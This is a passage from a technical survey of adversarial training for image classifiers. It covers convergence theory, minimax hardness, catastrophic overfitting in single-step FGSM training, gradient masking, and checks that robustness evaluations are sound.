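Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample to the corollary, in which updating the model with the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss whatever the learning rate. They also proposed a corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects a finite number of adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient at each, and looks for the best weighted average of these gradients. In the example with A and B, this would give the direction (0, −1).

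On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD training in the early stages, and training was more stable. The networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread across the batch. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still does better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain this. Many standard image classifiers have both, so this is a large exception.

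DDi's correction also depends on which adversarial examples the attack finds. If none of them is near B, the average cannot take B into account. If some have a much lower loss than the best response, DDi may make less progress on the worst case to avoid raising losses that do not yet affect it.

### How much the failed corollary matters

Training tends to move θ towards ties, where two perturbations share the highest loss, because it lowers the highest peak until another peak is equally high. Ties would be rare if θ were chosen at random. Mądry and colleagues make a similar argument about the kinks of ReLUs, which training should almost never hit exactly. Near-ties also matter, because real updates have a finite size. If the loss at A is 0.03 higher than at B, any step size above 0.03 along −a raises the robust loss.

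Training can recover from a bad step, however. If it starts from the exact tie, where the robust loss is 3, with a step size of 0.1 and both losses treated as linear in θ, a step along −a raises the robust loss to 3.1 and leaves B as the only best response. The next step, along −b, lowers the robust loss to 2.9 and makes A the best response again. Another step along −a lowers it to 2.7, the same value that three steps in the corrected direction would have reached.

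There is a general reason for this when g is convex in θ for every δ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of Danskin's theorem for this case, which says that the gradient at any best response is a subgradient of φ. The gradient therefore defines a flat surface that touches φ at θ and never rises above φ. A small enough step against a subgradient brings θ closer to any given parameter setting with a lower robust loss, even if the step raises the robust loss. In the example, the first step along −a raises the robust loss but reduces the distance to θ = (0, −1), where the robust loss is 2, from 1 to 0.91.

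The recovery depends on the attack finding B once B becomes the worst case. If PGD keeps returning A because the slope at the clean input leads there, ten training steps lower the loss at A from 3 to 1 and raise the loss at B from 3 to 4. The training loss then falls steadily while the robust loss rises.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD finds only local maxima and offer a partial justification. For each local maximum, one can choose a smaller set S′ in which it is the global maximum, and apply Danskin's theorem to S′. The resulting update lowers the worst-case loss over S′. In the example, S′ contains A but not B, so the robust loss can rise even when this guarantee holds. S′ may also change from one update to the next, so successive updates may lower different functions.

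In their experiments, the loss at the perturbed training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they took as evidence that training was solving the original problem. But that loss is only a lower bound on the robust loss, and in the example above it falls by 2 while the robust loss rises by 1. Their stronger evidence is that the trained networks withstood attacks other than the one used in training.

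### When the gradient vanishes

A poor perturbation can also stop training. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a substantially suboptimal solution of the inner problem can give a misleading update. In their example, a suboptimal perturbation gives an update of zero.

A network with a single ReLU can stall in the same way. Let its margin on an input x be

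1 − θ · max(0, x − 0.5),

with θ = 4. The clean input is 0, and the attacker may add any δ between −1 and 1. At the clean input the ReLU is off and the margin is 1, so the logistic loss is 0.31. Small changes to the input leave the margin at 1, so the input gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Small changes to θ have no effect either, so the parameter gradient is also zero and training leaves θ at 4. At δ = 1, however, the margin is −1, the label is wrong and the loss is 1.31. Reducing θ to zero would remove the problem without changing the output at the clean input.

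The Frank-Wolfe gap does not detect the stall, because the clean input is a stationary point and the gap there is zero. Liang and colleagues propose a more careful solver that reports how close it is to a stationary point, which helps identify searches that ended too early. But the search in this example starts at a stationary point, so neither a better stopping rule nor more steps would help.

Random starts help here because a quarter of the perturbation set has x above 0.5, where the ReLU is on and the slope leads to δ = 1. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a new random point each time training returns to an image, and see no benefit in several restarts per batch because training lasts many epochs. In this example, ten epochs would probably be enough to find the damaging region. But if only one start in a million led there, even a hundred epochs would almost certainly not be enough. Meanwhile,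 updates from other images might remove the weakness or make it worse.

### A convergence theorem for adversarial training

Wang and colleagues prove that adversarial training converges even if the attack is inexact, provided that every attack ends with a small Frank-Wolfe gap c. Let Φ be the average robust loss on the training set, and let τ be an upper limit on c. After T updates with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient of Φ over the run is, in expectation, at most

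4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2L²τ/μ.

Here σ² bounds the variance from using batches instead of the whole training set, and Δ is the starting robust loss minus its lowest possible value. M bounds how fast the gradient of Φ changes with θ, and L bounds how fast the parameter gradient of the loss changes with the input. The constant μ measures how strongly concave the loss is in the perturbation.

A hundred times as many updates make the first term ten times smaller. The second term does not depend on T, so it is a floor that longer training cannot lower. With L = 1, τ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, for example, the floor is 2, which corresponds to a gradient of length 1.4. Stronger attacks reduce τ, and the floor falls in proportion.

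The result requires μ to be positive, which the proof uses in two places. First, a strongly concave loss has only one best response, and when θ changes, the best response moves by at most a constant times 1/μ times the change. Φ therefore has a gradient that changes gradually. Second, strong concavity implies that a perturbation with c at most τ lies within √(τ/μ) of the best response, so the parameter gradient there differs from the correct one by at most L√(τ/μ). Squaring this error gives the floor, up to the factor of 2.

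Without strong concavity, a small c does not limit the distance to the best response. At the lower peak in the two-peak example, c is zero but the best response is 1.2 away. In the network with one ReLU, the attack always ends with c = 0, so the formula gives a floor of zero for any positive μ. But training never moves θ from 4, where the gradient of the robust loss is 0.37.

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes strong concavity, which rules out the multiple peaks that make the inner maximisation hard. Like Seidman and colleagues, they justify this assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues, whose result covers only the penalised loss.

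Their experiments did not fully meet the condition on c either. Each attack stops after ten steps, even if c is still above the method's threshold. Late in training, only a little over 40% of the perturbations had c below 0.1. The τ that bounds c for all of them is therefore larger than 0.1 and could be much larger, so the theorem does not explain the gain in measured robustness.

### Weaker assumptions and slower convergence

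Several researchers have replaced strong concavity with weaker conditions. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality, which requires that

(search gap) ≤ ‖∇ₓL‖² / (2μ)

at every perturbation. It allows several best responses, but every point with zero gradient must be one of them. This rules out the lower peak in the two-peak example, where the gradient is zero and the search gap is 2.

Plain concavity keeps the search gap below c but, unlike strong concavity, allows the best response to jump as the parameters change, so a small search gap does not guarantee a nearly correct gradient. Suppose the loss is 1 + θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is 1 + |θ|. At θ = 0.001, the best response is δ = 1 and the correct parameter gradient is +1. An attack that returns δ = −1 has a search gap of only 0.002, but the parameter gradient there is −1, so the update moves θ in the wrong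 direction.

The example also shows why the size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress. The slope of 1 + |θ| has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so it doesn't shrink as θ gets closer. Researchers instead use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the robust loss Φ. For each θ, they find the point p that minimises Φ(p) + L‖p − θ‖², where L now limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes in both variables together. They then measure progress by the length of the envelope's gradient, which is 2L‖θ − p‖. With L = 1 and θ = 0.01, p is 0 and the length is 0.02, which is small because θ is close to the minimum.

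Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove that the number of gradient evaluations needed to reduce this measure to s grows at least in proportion to 1/s³ with exact gradients and 1/s⁶ with noisy ones. Reducing s by a factor of ten therefore takes at least a thousand times as many exact gradients, or a million times as many noisy ones. In ordinary smooth non-convex minimisation, the corresponding factors are 100 and 10,000.

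The hard problems in the proof have a chain structure. Each parameter stays at zero until information from the previous one has passed through a whole block of the attacker's variables, so the algorithm must take many gradient steps on the inner problem to move each new parameter in θ away from zero. The bounds apply to methods that change a variable only after its gradient has been non-zero. Existing algorithms match both bounds, up to a logarithmic factor when gradients are exact, so a better method of this kind could do little to reduce the number of gradient computations in the worst case.

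The next table compares the costs with exact gradients. Each row gives the leading dependence on s and, where it applies, on the condition number κ, which is the smoothness constant divided by μ:

| Assumption about the loss in δ | Gradient evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| Strongly concave | √κ / s² |
| PŁ inequality | κ / s² |
| Concave | 1 / s³ |

These are worst-case rates over all problems that meet each assumption. Here s is measured by the Moreau envelope in the last row and by the gradient of the robust loss in the other two. Known methods achieve these rates up to logarithmic factors.

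Stochastic gradient descent ascent (SGDA), the simplest method, does worse than the table suggests. It takes one ascent step in δ for each descent step in θ, which is usually smaller. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that under the PŁ inequality, SGDA needs on the order of κ²/s² evaluations with exact gradients, even when its step sizes are well chosen. The ascent steps must also be larger than the descent steps by a factor of order κ², which is on the order of 10,000 if κ is 100. With a smaller ratio, SGDA can fail to find a stationary point because θ changes too quickly for the ascent steps in δ to keep up.

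Ha's results concern problems with no limit on the attacker's variable, so these numbers do not apply directly to an ℓ∞ ball. Adversarial training with PGD also takes several ascent steps before each model update, rather than SGDA's one, so the perturbation is better adapted to the current model. But the lower bounds show that convergence can require a lot of computation even when every stationary perturbation is a best response.

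### Very wide networks

Other proofs rely on assumptions about the network rather than about the shape of the loss in δ. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training of sufficiently wide networks reaches a low training loss. From suitable random initial weights, training can fit such a network to the data while changing each weight only slightly. Over such small changes, the network's scores are almost linear in the weights, so the loss at any fixed perturbation is almost convex in θ.

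The reasoning can be sketched with an exactly convex loss. Let ℓₜ(θ) be the training loss at the perturbations that the attack chose at step t. Let θ° be any parameters within a distance R of the starting point, and suppose that no gradient is longer than G. With a suitable fixed step size, gradient descent then satisfies

average of ℓₜ(θₜ) ≤ average of ℓₜ(θ°) + RG/√T.

This is a standard result about convex functions, and it holds even if an opponent chooses a new function at every step. The loss of θ° at the attack's perturbations cannot exceed its robust loss, so

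average loss under the attack ≤ robust loss of θ° + RG/√T.

If some network near the starting point is robust, training therefore reaches a low average loss against the attack. For example, with R = 10 and G = 1, the last term falls below 0.1 after 10,000 steps.

The argument never requires a single update to lower the robust loss, so the failure of the corollary does not affect it. It also requires nothing of the attack. An attack that always returned the clean image would satisfy the inequality, and training would then guarantee only a low loss on clean images. To turn the result into a guarantee about the robust loss, one has to add the search gap:

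average robust loss ≤ robust loss of θ° + average search gap + RG/√T.

If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, the search gap is zero, and the inequality guarantees that a low loss under the attack means a low robust loss. With PGD, training could reach zero loss under the attack while the robust loss remained as high as the average search gap. Mianjy and Arora address this weakness for two-layer networks by analysing PGD itself.

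The inequality also guarantees little if no robust θ° exists. Mądry and colleagues observed something like this when they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST against PGD. Some of the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they learned to classify well with ordinary training. Wider networks had lower loss under attack. A network whose output does not depend on its input can have a search gap of zero and be close to a stationary point of the robust loss, so a convergence theorem that only guarantees a small gradient does not rule out this outcome.

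### Weaker solutions to the joint problem

Since best responses are hard to compute, researchers have looked for weaker kinds of solution that an algorithm could find. The classical solution is a saddle point, a pair of θ and δ at which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. But *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* notes that saddle points may not exist when the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. It adds that conditions based on each side's own gradient may not match the aim of adversarial training, which is to choose θ to minimize the loss under the worst response.

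A local min-max point requires only that neither side can gain more than a small tolerance by moving within a small radius while the other side stays fixed. Even these points may not exist for useful combinations of radius and tolerance. Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, give the example sin(θ + δ). The defender can lower the loss at a crest by moving θ either way, the attacker can raise it at a trough by moving δ, and both can gain on a slope. Such points do exist if the tolerance is large enough relative to the radius, but then ordinary local minima and maxima already qualify, so the definition adds little.

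In 2020, Jin and colleagues proposed a different definition, the local minimax point, which accounts for the order of moves. At such a point, no small change to θ helps the defender once the attacker has responded with a small change to δ. The crests of sin(θ + δ) meet this definition because the attacker can cancel any change in θ with an equal and opposite change in δ. However, some other functions have no local minimax points.

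A point can satisfy both local definitions and still have a large search gap. The stalled network with one ReLU satisfies both at θ = 4 and δ = 0, because small changes to θ and δ don't change the loss. An attacker can still make the network predict the wrong label by choosing δ = 1.

Local solutions can be hard to find as well. Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete when linear constraints limit the players' choices. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, such as computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Ha also cites a 2026 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that finding even an approximate stationary point can be hard.

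These results apply to adversarial training with two caveats. Daskalakis and colleagues used constraints that tie the two players' choices together, whereas in adversarial training the allowed perturbations do not depend on θ. Their results also concern the worst case over all functions of a certain kind, as do the NP-hardness results for the inner maximisation, rather than the losses of networks trained on photographs.

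### An attacker who can only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi avoid having to find the worst perturbation by limiting the attacker. The attacker starts at the current perturbation and can only follow a greedy path, where the loss must keep rising or curving upwards enough, up to a small tolerance. The defender minimises the highest loss the attacker can reach. At a greedy adversarial equilibrium, the current perturbation is approximately a local maximum of the loss, and θ is approximately a local minimum of a smoothed version of the highest reachable loss.

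They prove that such an equilibrium always exists if the loss is bounded and its second derivatives change gradually. They also give an algorithm that finds one from any starting point. The number of evaluations it needs is polynomial in the number of variables, the required accuracy and the bounds on the function. This guarantee is much more general than those that assume concavity. The equilibrium differs from a local min-max point because the defender takes into account how the attacker would respond to a change in θ, including responses that end far from the current perturbation.

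However, the guarantee covers only attackers who climb from the starting point it assumes. In the two-peak example, every greedy path from the clean input ends at or before the lower peak, with a loss of at most about 1. To reach the peak with a loss of 3, the attacker would have to cross the valley at δ = 0.9, where the loss is 0. An attacker who uses random restarts can start on the other side of the valley. Such attackers are realistic, and restarts were very effective against logit squeezing.

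The theorem also requires smooth functions and places no limit on the size of θ or δ, so it does not directly cover a ReLU network with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ ball. Mangoubi and Vishnoi point out that their theorem does not contradict the hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues, because the theorem covers unconstrained problems.

### Sampling the perturbation set

The true worst case can remain the goal if the perturbation set is small enough to cover with trial points. Training then minimises the highest loss among those points. By the earlier covering argument, the error in the robust loss is at most Lβ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes and β is the covering distance. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* improves on this by also using the gradient at each trial point.

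The method replaces the loss f at a trial point δ with

q(θ, δ) = f(θ, δ) + max over z in S of [ ⟨∇f, z − δ⟩ − (K/2)‖z − δ‖² ],

where ∇f is the gradient in the perturbation and K is larger than the constant that limits how fast this gradient changes. The added term is a gain that the attacker is certain to obtain by taking one projected gradient step from δ. The value q is therefore at least the loss at the trial point and never more than the robust loss. With q in place of f, the error in the robust loss is at most Kβ².

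This bound requires no concavity, so it holds for a smooth loss with any number of peaks. It also carries over to training, where the lowest worst-case value for the sampled problem is within Kβ² of the lowest possible robust loss. If L and K are both about 1, an error of 0.01 requires trial points within 0.01 of every perturbation with f, but only within 0.1 with q. For a five-dimensional perturbation set, using q reduces the number of points by a factor of about 100,000.

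Even so, the method is infeasible for photographs. Its algorithm also finds only approximately stationary parameters for the sampled problem, which may not be optimal. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* reports tests on a synthetic example and on robust logistic regression with two small public datasets, where q gave a lower average robust loss on test data than plain sampling. Its formulation of adversarial training adds the same perturbation to every training input, so one set of trial points is enough. In the usual formulation, the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each input, and training would have to evaluate all the trial points for each input.

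## How training can widen the gap

The convergence results in the last section add the search gap at the end, as if it were a fixed property of the attack. But the gap also depends on the network, and training changes the network. For any parameters,

loss under the attack = robust loss − search gap.

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the attack, which is the robust loss minus the search gap. This loss can therefore fall because the robust loss falls or because the gap grows. Suppose one network has a robust loss of 1.0 and a gap of 0.1, and another has a robust loss of 3.0 and a gap of 2.8. The loss under the attack is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the second network scores better on the training objective even though it is much less robust.

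Evidence that an attack is nearly optimal on one network therefore does not show that it is nearly optimal on a network trained against it. An exact solver might confirm the gap of 0.1 on the first network. Training then moves through many other parameter settings towards a low loss under this attack, and that loss is also low at settings where the attack fails badly.

Training can weaken the attack only indirectly. Each update holds the perturbation fixed, and an FGSM perturbation changes only when the slope of the loss at some pixel changes sign, so no term in the update pushes the attack toward weaker perturbations. But updates become small once the loss under the attack is low, whether the network has become robust or the attack now misses the perturbations that would raise the loss.

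Training on a certificate does not have this problem, because a low upper bound guarantees a low robust loss, however training achieved it.

### Trained on one step

Mądry and colleagues provide the clearest figures. They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
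| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Seven-step PGD also reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 0.0%. By this measure, the network was slightly less robust than one trained without adversarial examples.

FGSM is a reasonable attack on the other two networks. It removes 68% as much accuracy as 20-step PGD does on the ordinary network, and 75% as much on the PGD-trained one. Testing FGSM on only those two networks would not have revealed that it finds nothing on the third.

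The FGSM-trained network was still vulnerable to single steps in other directions. Its accuracy fell to 53.7% when Mądry and colleagues attacked it with FGSM perturbations computed on the ordinary wide network. Its own gradients had become less useful than the other network's for finding perturbations that fooled it.

The model was also more accurate on FGSM pictures than on clean ones, so the perturbations were helping it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. The FGSM-trained network in that paper correctly labelled 76.6% of clean pictures and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM pictures.

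FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the perturbations for the two labels are opposites. A network that recognises the pattern can infer the label from the perturbation without using the picture's content. Kurakin and colleagues recommend one-step attacks that use the network's predicted label instead. With an attack that did not leak the label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean pictures and 72.0% to 73.4% on altered ones.

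One-step training can work when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find perturbations similar to PGD's.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training takes a lot of computation, which gave researchers a reason to return to single-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training could produce a robust CIFAR-10 network in 12 minutes if each step began at a random point in the perturbation set. Seven-step PGD took 69 minutes. They also named the way FGSM training fails, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images.

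A one-dimensional example shows how the starting point and step size can matter. Let ε = 1, and let the margin be 1 at the clean input. As δ increases from 0, the margin falls steadily to −1 at δ = 0.5 and then rises to 2 at δ = 1. It also rises as δ decreases from 0. FGSM steps from the clean input to δ = 1, where the logistic loss is 0.13, lower than the clean loss of 0.31. The best response is δ = 0.5, with a loss of 1.31.

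The table sets the chance that a one-step attack lands on a wrong label in this example beside the accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Start | Step size | Chance of a wrong label in the example | Measured accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | ε | 0% | 0.00% |
| Random | ε | 21% | 44.01% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 21% | 46.06% |
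| Random | 2ε | 0% | 0.00% |

With a step of 2ε, every random start ends at one of the two edges, so training misses the damaging perturbations in between. In a similar explanation, Wong and colleagues suggested that training perturbations need to span the whole set, whereas FGSM from the clean input changes each pixel only by ±ε or not at all.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by rounding each ten-step PGD perturbation to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Training on these corners gave 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the ball was not necessary. The one-dimensional example cannot show this because it has only two corners. With thousands of pixels, ten gradient steps can find a damaging corner when a single step finds a harmless one.

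One explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. If the start does not affect the signs of the slopes, the average squared change per pixel is two thirds of ε² for a step of ε, 0.79ε² for a step of 1.25ε, and the full ε² for a step of 2ε. The possible error from curvature is proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, so a random start with a step of ε reduces it by about a third.

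A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD after random-start training and 30.65% after PGD training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the success of random starts to recovery from overfitting. When the network begins to overfit, a random start can still lead to a useful attack direction, and training on that perturbation helps the network recover. To test this, the study removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training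 failed after about 15,000 batches.

### Seventy-five batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches to follow the collapse at a much finer scale. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next, and most of that drop happened within 75 batches.

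Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The only warning was a decline in this cosine over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Measurements taken once per epoch did not reliably detect that decline.

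Pictures with the smallest clean margins tended to fail first. About 16% of the pictures that were robust at the start of this period failed at least 100 batches before the median picture. The order was fairly similar in a second, separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

Pan then compared the weights with their running average over recent batches, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. He moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. By the identity at the start of this section, if the robust loss rises while the loss under the attack stays flat, the search gap widens by the same amount.

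Pan concludes that the training loss does not push the weights back because the change barely affects it. On this account, training allows the gap to widen, but the wider gap does not reduce the loss. His evidence does not settle the matter. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the weights they average, so starting the line at the average could hide a drop in loss from the collapse. Pan also says that the drift under plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually pulls the average along with it, which suggests that something in training favours the collapse.

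Other recent explanations describe the collapsed network from different angles:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples appear before the collapse. Their loss is lower than that of the clean picture, as at δ = 1 in the one-dimensional example. It proposes a penalty that discourages them.
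- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer when a trigger pattern appears. The FGSM perturbation is the trigger, which fits the earlier observations of label leaking.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share.

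These accounts are compatible, and they don't establish which change comes first, except that the abnormal examples precede the collapse.

### Remedies and their results

*SORA* (2026), which proposes attacks that use second-order information, groups earlier remedies by strategy, such as adding randomness, adapting the step size or penalising bad behaviour. One well-known penalty is GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. It is large when the gradients at the clean input and at a random nearby point differ in direction, so it encourages a loss that is closer to linear. Computing it requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training significantly slower.

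*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* uses the length of the perturbation as a warning sign of collapse. A Frank-Wolfe attack that starts at the clean input returns a weighted average of corners of the ℓ∞ ball, each determined by the signs of a gradient. If every gradient has the same signs, the result is itself a corner, which has the largest Euclidean length the ℓ∞ constraint allows. If half the signs flip between two equally weighted steps, the length is only 71% of that maximum. On CIFAR-10, the length dropped when the network collapsed, and the drop was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time. The paper's training method adds two attack steps when the average length is too small and halves the number of steps when it is large enough.

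Pan's comparison gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, after training with ε = 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM with larger noise and no clipping | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
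| FGSM started from earlier perturbations | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which is usually from before the collapse. PGD training without averaged weights reaches 44.33% on CIFAR-10, about six points lower than with them. Averaging could therefore explain part of any difference between methods that use it and methods that don't.

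Pan's method penalises differences between the model's scores for a clean picture and for its attacked version. It also resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan calculates that this result is still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One run was sensitive to the reset's timing. A threshold of eight points led to 50.61% accuracy, but a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

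Early stopping and resets both rely on a stronger attack to monitor a weaker one, so they cannot detect a failure that the stronger attack misses. Pan reports one collapsed run that kept high accuracy under PGD on the held-out pictures but lost its robustness on test pictures. He knows of no statistic from the held-out pictures that would have revealed the failure.

### Is multi-step training immune?

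The selection argument applies to every attack that can miss the worst perturbation, however many steps it takes. An attack with more steps is harder to mislead, because the network's gradients have to point the wrong way at many points along the path, but a few steps may not be enough. After the collapse that Pan studied, a network had an accuracy of up to 86% against three-step PGD, though ten-step PGD broke it almost completely. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* also warns that training with too few PGD steps can teach a network to make its loss highly non-linear instead of becoming robust.

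Exact solvers provide some direct evidence about longer attacks. In ℓ∞ tests by Carlini and colleagues and by Tjeng and colleagues, these attacks were about as accurate on small MNIST networks after PGD training as after standard training or training on an upper bound.

Wong and colleagues made a similar check with two small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% according to an exact solver. The network trained with random-start FGSM had 97.53% and 96.8%. If the solver reached a definite answer for every digit, PGD missed 38% of the vulnerable digits on the first network and 30% on the second. Those shares are large, but they do not suggest that training with one step (FGSM) rather than forty (PGD) made much difference to the gap for these networks.

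All of this evidence comes from small networks and MNIST. Wong and colleagues could not verify either network at ε = 0.3, the radius used in training. They could not verify their CIFAR-10 networks at all, and one-step training collapsed on those networks. For large networks trained with PGD, the evidence that the gap has stayed small is that other attacks do only slightly better than PGD. Even so, there are small signs of specialisation. For example, Auto-PGD found more errors than BETA did on the networks that Robey and colleagues trained with BETA.

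### Gradient masking

A collapsed network is an example of gradient masking, which can also come from a defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms and a way round each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation without a useful slope, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but uses the slope of a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.
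- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence changes the network or the input at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when the defence adds a very long computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the picture first. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

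PGD training was among the nine and withstood the attacks. It adds no rounding, randomness or inner loop to the network, so the attacker can use the network's ordinary gradients. Mądry and colleagues had already run many of the checks that expose masking, such as longer attacks, attacks from other networks and larger values of ε. FGSM training adds nothing to the network either, yet it produced masking in the experiments above, so the absence of suspicious components does not rule out masking. The evidence that PGD training is robust is therefore limited to the attacks that people have tried.

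### Confidence that looks like robustness

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows how a network can appear robust without any change to its answers. The experiments used a language model, DeBERTa, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The Textfooler attack, which replaces words to change the predicted label, reduced the model's accuracy from 88.96% to 17.82%.

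The experimenters then divided the model's scores by a small constant, called the temperature. This leaves every predicted label the same but pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1. Average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 54.35%. The model still misclassified the original damaging reviews, but the attack could no longer measure which word changes brought the model closer to a mistake.

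An attacker can undo this by choosing a temperature that makes the model's confidence realistic again, searching for damaging reviews on the rescaled model, and then submitting them to the original model. With this correction, accuracy returned to exactly 17.82%.

Training can create the same effect by accident. Danskin's Descent Direction, the corrected update from the last section, appeared to raise accuracy under Textfooler to 56.54% in these experiments, but accuracy fell to 18.36% after recalibration. The cause was a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Adding this step to ordinary training led to a similar drop, from 47.22% before recalibration to 18.79% after. Recalibration therefore removes most of the method's apparent benefit on this task, though this doesn't refute the theory behind it.

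Training at a high temperature gave a smaller gain that recalibration did not remove. Accuracy under Textfooler, measured after recalibration, rose from 18.79% to 26.83%. This gain may be real robustness, but accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Checking that an attack works

An evaluator can look for signs of masking by increasing ε. Accuracy under a working attack should fall as ε grows, because a larger perturbation set contains every smaller one, and it should eventually reach zero. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a network can do no better than give them all one label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is possible only if the attack failed.

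Passing this test provides little evidence about how well an attack works at smaller perturbation sizes. An attack may succeed at ε = 0.5, where nearly every direction leads to an error, and still miss the few damaging perturbations within ε = 8/255.

A second check compares attacks with different amounts of information. An attack that uses the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one that uses random trials or another network's gradients. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fails this check because its accuracy is 95.1% under its own FGSM perturbations but only 53.7% under those from the ordinary network. Pan's networks pass because the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no errors on them that the gradient attacks had missed.

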